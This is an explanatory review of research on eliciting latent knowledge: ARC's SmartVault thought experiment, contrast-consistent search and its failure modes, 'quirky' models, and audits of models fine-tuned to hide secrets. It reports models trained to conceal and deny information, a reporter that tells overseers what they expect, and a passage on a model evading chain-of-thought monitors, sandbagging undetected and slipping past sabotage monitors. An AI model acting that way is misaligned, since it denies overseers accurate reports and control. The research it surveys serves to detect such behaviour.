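# Extracting latent knowledge from a model's activations when its outputs are false

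## The problem of a model that knows more than it says

AI safety research on extracting latent knowledge tries to find out what a language model knows by examining its internal computation instead of relying on its answers. Latent knowledge is information that a model has and can use but does not state in its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gave the problem its best-known form in December 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Researchers have since developed two main families of methods. In one, the researcher picks a question, such as whether a statement is true, and looks for the answer in the model's internals. In the other, the researcher has no particular question and tries to turn the internals into readable text, hoping that it will contain information the model has not stated.

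### What there is to read inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector and from the vectors at earlier positions in the text, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

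A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They differ from its weights, which stay the same for every text once training has set them. If a model has just read a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it may well write "Rome" to fit the story, while its activations still carry some trace of the fact that the tower is in Paris.

The simplest tool for finding such a trace is a linear probe. A researcher runs a thousand statements through the model, say, half of them true and half false, and saves the residual stream at one layer for each. If $x$ is the saved vector, the probe computes

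$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that bring $p$ close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The model itself does not change. The researcher can then apply the same $w$ to a new statement and take a high $p$ as a reading of "true". This recipe needs labels; contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method that looks for a truth-like direction without them. Either way the researcher needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A tester with black-box access sees only what goes in and what comes out.

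### Four ways to get a false answer

Reading activations helps with some false answers much more than with others.

Sometimes a model's output is false because the model itself is mistaken. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare this case, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, to a football referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate. If a linesman wrongly reports a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but mistaken. A model in that position has no better answer stored anywhere. At most, its activations might reveal that it was unsure.

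A model can also say what its listener expects. This is partly because language models first learn to continue human text. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always the true one, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, points out. Later training on human ratings can add flattery. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model works out what its questioner probably believes and delights him by saying that his outgroup causes all problems.

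Trained concealment means teaching a model to withhold a particular fact. Researchers do this to test their methods on a model when they already know the withheld fact.

Strategic deception means systematically causing a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. Some researchers who build lie detectors require intent, while others count any statement that the model believes to be false, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field.

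In ARC's central example, a model that has only learned to give the answers people expect is enough to cause the problem, even without strategic deception.

### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. Humans rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video this model rates highest.

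Some of those action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. The owner judges them by the video alone, and a plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal looks as good on video as one that ends with the real diamond. Yet the predictor must in some sense distinguish the two, because it could hardly predict what a doctored camera will show without representing the doctoring.

ARC's first proposal adds a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer the vault owner's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires correct answers, which humans have only for easy scenes. The developers therefore let a weak AI run the vault, because people can follow its plans and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They train the reporter on these scenes and hope it will also answer honestly in harder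 ones.

To see what could go wrong, the report's authors suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which arrows run from one variable to those that depend on it, with probabilities attached. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". Two reporters could then come out of the same training:

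- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It goes through the points in space, finds the one that holds the diamond, and sets the human's location variable to match.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, from the predictor. It feeds them into a copy of the human's net and reports what a person would conclude from them.

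On the training scenes, a person can always tell what happened, so a person's conclusion is always true. Both reporters therefore answer every question correctly and have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the data favours neither. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator does better. Suppose the human labellers get 10 scenes in 1,000 wrong in some predictable way. Training penalises the direct translator for its correct answers on all 10, while the simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because the problem they describe arises even with perfect labels.

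Suppose the strong AI now takes over, and its search finds a plan in which a robber puts a photograph of the pedestal in front of the lens and steals the diamond. The predicted video shows the diamond on the pedestal the whole time. In the predictor's net, though, the points above the pedestal contain air, and the diamond is at a point inside the robber's bag. The direct translator looks up those points and answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, as the owner would after watching the video. Anyone who used the simulator to screen plans would approve this one, and the search would be rewarded for finding more like it.

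### Builder and breaker

ARC tested ideas on paper, as a game for two players. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker looks for a counterexample, which consists of a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce from it. If the breaker finds one, however unlikely, the builder has to propose another strategy.

Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras and other sensors is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor, and the owner would have to keep improving the sensors as his security system's plans became more sophisticated.

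Better labels solve part of the problem. A trusted human could operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, so the direct translator scores better. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more diligent human, one who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter agrees with every label the operator can supply, but it still misses an attack that works through some property of transistors unknown to any human.

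Perhaps AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, may acquire some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than any process that ends with a human understanding them. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. Training the second might take far more resources, and ARC wanted a solution that adds only a little to the resources required. Even if humans could adopt the predictor's entire net, it might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond". ARC calls finding the right correspondence ontology identification, and labelling strategies don't solve this problem.

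The builder can also penalise properties of the reporter itself, regardless of its answers. A penalty on complexity probably favours the translator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only something like a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of the human stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler program. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats a penalty on computing time as more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and leaves open the possibility that some version would work. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

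None of this measures how often real training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found no strategy that survived the breaker, but they did not show that the simple strategy fails in practice. They acknowledge that people who are optimistic about alignment often expect the simple strategy to work, but they want a method that succeeds whether or not the optimists are right.

### A formal version

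Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of causes and effects. Their nodes represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent observes when it decides. In their version of ELK, the decision $D$ is an answer to a question about a variable $Y$ that the developers cannot observe. The developers therefore cannot reward an answer for matching $Y$, so the diagram has no arrow from $Y$ to the utility.

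The definition of honesty needs two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one, $M^A$, for the agent's own picture of the world. An answer $y$ is truthful if $Y$ really has the value $y$. It is honest if

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y},$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for everything the agent observes. An honest answer, in other words, is the agent's best guess. The misled referee gives one.

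The first result is that, under some technical conditions, an agent's honest policies are exactly its truthful ones if it observes enough to guess $Y$ correctly and is capable enough to do so. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones. But somebody has to recognise the true answers, and evaluators can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

Two theorems follow from that. The first is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes have a learnable pattern, then every agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's standard, under any shift in conditions, is dishonest. Such an agent reports what the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call it the evaluation simulator, which is ARC's human simulator with any checking mechanism in the human's place. The second theorem is that training may still produce the evaluation simulator when the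 evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In their example, a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's accurate labels may have learned either to spot correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Nobody can tell which until the model meets a bug too subtle for the engineer to catch.

The second theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns training strategies that are indifferent between all agents that do equally well in training, and such a strategy can return any of them almost by definition. Gradient descent surely favours some of these agents over others, but nobody has shown whether it favours honest ones. The proof also assumes that the agent and developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem of the missing "diamond" does not arise. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*,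 the note that announced the 2021 work, treats mapping between the AI's model of the world and the human's as the core difficulty. The theorem does rule out certainty from feedback on behaviour alone, and the authors suggest interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, as one possible source of better feedback.

### The agenda in practice

Arb Research describes this research agenda as decoding the "true" beliefs in a model's activations even when its output is deceptive or false. The rationale is that powerful models may know things they do not say, for instance that they are being tested. If supervisors could read such knowledge directly from the model's internals, they could oversee a model that tries to deceive them, or one whose work is too hard for them to check. Arb Research lists the agenda's target as the worst case, a world where models commonly seek power and can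 deceive without having practised. It estimates that 20 to 40 full-time researchers work on the agenda. Arb Research shows no calculation for this figure and spent only about two hours on each entry in its survey, so the figure is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The worst-case label is an awkward fit for the tools researchers use. A linear probe fitted to human-labelled statements is itself a very small reporter, so ARC's objection applies to it directly: the probe may have learned what people would call true instead of what is true. Its simplicity should help if the model represents truth in some simple way, which experiments would have to establish.

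Developers also have a more immediate reason to examine a model's internals. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring this text, the chain of thought, has been an easier substitute for reading activations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text. The company still concludes that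 the results reinforce the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Astra's design worries some outsiders for a related reason. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models reasoned in steps that no human could read. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

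## Probes that ask whether a statement is true

The best-known attempt to keep human mistakes out of a linear probe did without labels altogether.

### Searching for truth without labels

Truth is logically consistent, so if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is the wrong one. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned that few other things a model represents would be consistent in this way. Their method, CCS, looks for a direction in the activations that has this consistency.

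In CCS, the researcher first writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. The researcher runs both texts through the model and saves the activations at the last token. The two vectors differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, in a step called normalisation, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and the average of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector.

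A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average value of

$$L = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the second term increases the loss unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 and 0.3. The first term is $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$, the second is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and the loss is 0.10. Two values of 0.5 add up to 1 but give a loss of 0.25. To get an answer, the researcher averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, here 0.8 and 0.7, and treats an average above 0.5 as a yes.

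CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. A probe that gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" has a loss of 0.10, and so does a probe that gives 0.3 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No", even though their answers are opposite. Burns and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one of them must be true, so "A or B" is true and its group is the true one. In their experiments, they instead scored both possible labellings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so no reported accuracy could fall below 50%.

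*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compared contrast-consistent search (CCS) with zero-shot answers in six language models on ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. A zero-shot answer is the one the model rates as more probable when it has seen no examples. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot answers after a correction for models that lean towards one answer. (These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the test datasets.) A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. CCS therefore recovered some information that the outputs did not show, but its lead was modest and it missed much of what a linear probe could have read.

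CCS was designed to work when a model's outputs are false. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers in front of each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, hoping that the models would then give false answers too. Only UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, got clearly worse. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

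This is weak evidence that knowledge survives a false output. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the strange text may simply have confused UnifiedQA. The result also depended on where the researchers read the activations. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was actively lying.

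### Alice's opinion

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. For any property that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions with the property and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, so the probe is optimal even though its outputs don't depend on which statements are true.

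A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Wherever a probe's answer differs from some arbitrary answer, replace both of its probabilities by one minus their value. The probe now gives the arbitrary answers, and its loss is unchanged. (This holds for a corrected loss; the original slightly favours low probabilities.)

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations could implement them or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a randomly chosen opinion to each review, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In a cruder version, the researchers ended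 half the texts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Many CCS probes then detected the final word with 100% accuracy but classified the reviews no better than chance.

In the Alice experiment, the CCS probe did not find the answer to the question. It may have found Alice's belief instead, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only have detected whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end of the text.

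CCS seems to get most of its accuracy from the contrast pairs and little from the logical consistency that its loss rewards. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use consistency. Applied to the differences within contrast pairs, it gave largely the same answers as CCS, and in Burns and colleagues' own tests it was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

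Farquhar and colleagues doubt that researchers could list every feature in a model that behaves like truth and pick out the model's own knowledge, because there may be too many such features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. ARC's human simulator would also pass a test for consistency.

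### Removing the distraction

The word "Banana" can mislead CCS even though it appears in both halves of a contrast pair and so should cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features, such as a text that contains both "positive" and "Banana". Suppose the gap between the two halves of a pair is $c + d$ in texts with "Banana" and $c - d$ in texts with "Shed". Normalisation over the whole dataset subtracts the average gap, $c$, leaving $d$ in half the pairs and $-d$ in the other half. This signal satisfies both terms of the CCS loss but tracks the random word.

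Cluster normalisation removes this signal by averaging the two vectors in each pair, grouping pairs whose averages are similar, and normalising each group separately. The "Banana" pairs end up in the same group, so the subtraction removes all of $c + d$, and with it the word's effect. The difference between true and false should remain. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so its average should not indicate which is which. Laurito and colleagues say that this assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

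On Mistral-7B, their method raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. Probes fitted with labels reached 94% and 85%, respectively. The original problem was also somewhat smaller than the 2023 paper suggested, since Alice's opinion distracted CCS less in these models than in Chinchilla. On all three models they tried, Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce a subtler experiment in which Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism.

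Cluster normalisation does not help when the prompt changes whose knowledge the model is simulating, because there is no stray word whose effect it could remove. On questions about common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, it scored 65% and 76%. A probe fitted with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the activations carried the information in both cases, but the unsupervised methods found less of it with the plain prompt.

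CCS-Lib, a Python package published in October 2025, implements CCS and a related method based on principal components. Researchers can use it to run both methods on models from Hugging Face.

### Models that make mistakes on cue

To test whether a probe still works when the output is false, researchers need a model whose errors they control. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. Each model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 as true.

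The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one the probe learned.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one; guessing gives 0.5. To express how much of the truth a probe recovered, they computed

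$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method, a supervised probe that reads both halves of a contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In a harder test, the researchers trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

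CCS recovered 54% in the harder test. It needs no labels, so it can in principle also train on hard questions and on Bob's prompts, which was supposed to be its advantage. When Mallen and colleagues trained it that way, the share recovered fell to 15%.

Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, while some in later layers switched to Bob's. The researchers chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on its training distribution as the best layer's probe did. This rule requires no knowledge of Bob's errors.

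These results are the best evidence here that a probe can find the truth behind a false output. But Bob's habit was added to an already trained model, mostly with a fine-tuning technique that makes only small changes to the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. The truth might be harder to recover from a model that had learned to mislead over a long training run.

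### Wrong answers from ordinary models

Ordinary models also get some questions wrong even when a probe can find the right answer in their activations. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) cites several earlier works with this finding, including *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge. Park and colleagues extend the finding to eleven multiple-choice benchmarks by training two probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose.

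On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option 56.7% of the time, and the knowledge probe did so 76.3% of the time. On questions that invite stereotypes about age, the figures were 59.9% and 89.1%. On most tests of plain knowledge, the probe was barely more accurate than the model. The difference was 0.2 percentage points on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. The probe therefore helped most on questions with a tempting wrong answer, and did not reveal unstated knowledge across subjects in general.

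Part of the gain on stereotypes may come simply from the probe learning, from the benchmark's labels, that "undetermined" is often the right option. In about half of these questions, the text doesn't contain enough information, so "undetermined" is correct, but Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases. Choosing it more often would by itself raise the probe's score.

Park and colleagues also edit the residual stream as the model answers, making the smallest change that brings the prediction probe's output into line with the knowledge probe's. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to as much as 73.5%. The result shows that the edited directions influence the answer, but not that the model already represented the correct one. The edit feeds the output of the knowledge probe, which was trained on labels, into the model, and it would work just as well if the probe, rather than the model, had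 computed the answer. When another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered TruthfulQA in its own words, the edit raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### Expecting to be right

A probe can also be useful before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the activations at the last token of a question to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Their probe is even simpler than the earlier ones. Its direction is the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for questions it got wrong.

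They trained it on trivia questions for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained a separate predictor on a numerical summary of the question's text, with no access to the model's activations. The AUROC scores for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were as follows:

| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
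|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training subject) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

Transfer from trivia worked for facts and even for sums such as 5 plus 2, but failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. The probe scored between 0.499 and 0.601 on GSM8K across the six models. One plausible reason is that success on such a problem depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the probe is applied. A direction trained on GSM8K itself predicted success on GSM8K reasonably well, so the activations contained some signal, but along a different direction from the one learned from trivia.

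A high score on this probe means that the model will probably answer correctly. It doesn't reveal the correct answer, and this prediction can be wrong. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and the question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" had especially low scores, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction can also be interpreted as a measure of confidence. That is useful for catching unintentional mistakes, but a model that withholds a fact it knows may be quite confident, and this probe would not reveal the fact.

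### Reading the model or learning the task

An objection to all the labelled probes is that a probe with thousands of weights could combine information in the activations, such as the text's topic and wording, into an answer that the model never reached. The probe's accuracy would then measure how well it had learned the task, and high accuracy on more questions of the same kind can't rule this out.

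Transfer to different questions is better evidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models. The predictor that saw only the text beat the probe on trivia in five of them, but the probe did better on questions about cities in all six. The text predictor had apparently learned which trivia questions tend to be hard, which is little help on other topics. The probe seems to have found something in the model that also applies to other questions, and it needed as few as 160 examples to work well. But the directions learned from narrower datasets were mostly unrelated to one another, and the researchers accept that some of them reflect quirks of the dataset.

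By this standard, the evidence from Park and colleagues is weaker, because their probes often transferred poorly between benchmarks, with some success between tasks that require similar skills. The quirky models provide stronger evidence, since a probe trained on Alice's easy questions kept giving correct answers to Bob's hard ones. However, probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts also did not switch to the model's output when moved to Alice's prompts. The activations seem to support more than one reading, and the training labels help determine which one the probe picks up.

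Those labels come from people. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what humans know or think it knows. Like ARC's reporter, a probe trained on questions that people can check could later follow either the model's knowledge or people's beliefs. Mallen and colleagues test this only in part when they move from easy to hard questions, because the hard questions involve larger numbers and smaller cities, and the researchers knew all the answers.

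## Reading out secrets that nobody has named in advance

A linear probe is little help to an auditor who suspects a model is hiding something but doesn't know what to ask about. Open-ended methods turn activations into words, which the auditor can check for anything unexpected.

### Three models with a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tests such methods on three kinds of model trained to use a piece of information while denying that they have it.

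- The secret-word model plays a version of the party game Taboo. It gives hints about one word, such as "gold", but never states it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the word itself never appears, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse demands for the word.
- The encoded-instruction model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The instruction might be to answer in the style of a telegram. About 43,000 examples taught the model to follow such instructions and 5,000 taught it not to reveal them.
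- The gender model, also built on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 questions and answers that suit a user of one gender. When a user asks how much iron they need, the training answer is 18 mg a day for the female version and 8 mg for the male one. A further 150 examples taught the model to refuse when users ask what their gender is.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples about one subject can bias a model's activations towards that subject and make the secret unrealistically easy to find. The researchers therefore added ten times as much unrelated chat data. In an earlier draft, they had trained the secret-word and gender models without this extra data, which made white-box methods look far too effective on the secret-word model.

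The researchers also checked that each model had learned its secret. They asked the secret-word model for a hint about any word, gave the encoded-instruction model instructions it had not seen in training, and gave the gender model 400 two-option questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. The fine-tuned models did much better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did with the secret in the prompt.

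### From activations to words

The logit lens takes the conversion into next-token probabilities that a model makes after its last layer and applies it early. If $h$ is the residual stream vector at a middle layer, the logit lens computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector, $W_U$ holds one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The auditor receives the most probable tokens. The secret-word game first appeared in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which used twenty such models. In the one that hid the word "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

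A variant compares $h$ directly with each token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that represents the token at the model's input:

$$\cos(h, e_t) = \frac{h \cdot e_t}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}.$$

The auditor again receives the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens predicts the next token, while this comparison may detect a word the model represents at the current position.

A different approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. The dictionary for the "smile" model had about 16,000 directions. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept. To find out what a feature represents, researchers can collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts have in common, or look up the tokens whose embeddings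 are closest to it.

Some features are active on almost any text and reveal little about a particular one. To push these down the list, Cywiński and colleagues scored each feature $f$ by

$$s_f = \bar{a}_f \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's mean activation over the token positions they examined, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. Suppose one feature has a mean activation of 10 and is active on half of all tokens, while another has a mean of 4 and is active on one token in a thousand. With natural logarithms, the common feature scores 6.9 and the rare one 27.6.

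In one example from the paper, a user asks the female version of the gender model what their gender is, and the model replies that it has no information about this. To check the denial, the researchers take the layer 23 activations for the first-person pronoun in the question, because they expect the model to represent the user's gender there. The logit lens turns these activations into a list of 200 tokens, and the sparse autoencoder turns them into a list of 200 features. Both lists contain strong signs that the user is female.

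The auditor in these tests is a smaller language model than the one it examines. It handles long lists poorly, so it first goes through the feature descriptions in batches of 50 and keeps only those about gender. It then guesses "male" or "female". The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and the readings were often more ambiguous.

### How often the auditor guessed right

The researchers tested the auditor on two sets of questions: ordinary ones that let the model use its secret, such as requests for a hint, and direct demands to reveal it. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, the first for ordinary questions and the second for direct ones. For the encoded instruction, the auditor had five guesses, and the percentages measure how close the best one came to the instruction's meaning.

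| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 42.1 / 1.1 | 23.7 / 13.4 | 51.8 / 50.5 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 / 4.1 | 18.5 / 21.4 | 68.2 / 66.2 |
| With tokens from embedding similarity | 85.1 / 2.8 | 48.8 / 52.2 | 55.7 / 57.9 |
| With feature descriptions | 62.4 / 1.4 | 19.9 / 26.3 | 85.4 / 87.0 |
| With tokens closest to the features | 84.7 / 2.9 | 35.0 / 42.5 | 57.6 / 60.7 |

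The extra information did come from the fine-tuned models. When the researchers took the same readings from the original Gemma, the auditor's success rate on the secret word fell from 42% to between 9% and 30%, and the auditor did no better than chance on gender.

No method was best for every secret, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect wouldn't know which method to trust. Feature descriptions were by far the most useful for gender but the least useful for the secret word, and on ordinary questions they made the auditor slightly worse at guessing the encoded instruction.

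Almost no method worked on direct questions about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse such a question without using the word. To give a hint, the model has to represent the word, and white-box methods can then find it. Any method of reading activations can miss something the model knows if the model doesn't represent it in the activations the auditor examines.

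### Weak methods or shallow secrets?

On direct questions, black-box sampling beat every method that reads the model's internals in all three settings. It succeeded 7% of the time for the secret word, 97% for the encoded instruction and 98% for gender.

Part of the reason is that the models hid their secrets badly. The researchers could get the secret-word model to reveal "gold" in other languages, so the training seems to have suppressed the English word more than the concept. The model's hints also gave the word away. In the May 2025 experiments, a separate language model that read only the hints found the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the models. The logit lens found it for 75%, even with five candidate words per attempt.

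However, the white-box methods also had advantages that a real auditor would lack. The researchers chose which tokens to read with the secret in mind, such as pronouns when the secret was gender, and told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Without that hint, the auditor would have had no reason to discard every feature unrelated to gender. The 87% result therefore shows that sparse autoencoders can help confirm a suspicion, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reveal something nobody suspected.

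An auditor with both kinds of access should probably try sampling first. The experiments don't show which approach would do better against well-hidden secrets. Sampling failed only on direct questions about the secret word, and the white-box methods failed on those too.

### Secrets that researchers did not plant

Open-weight models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of the Uyghurs, or answer them falsely. Sometimes they answer the same questions correctly, so they have the information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses this behaviour to test elicitation methods on models that no researcher had trained to keep a secret.

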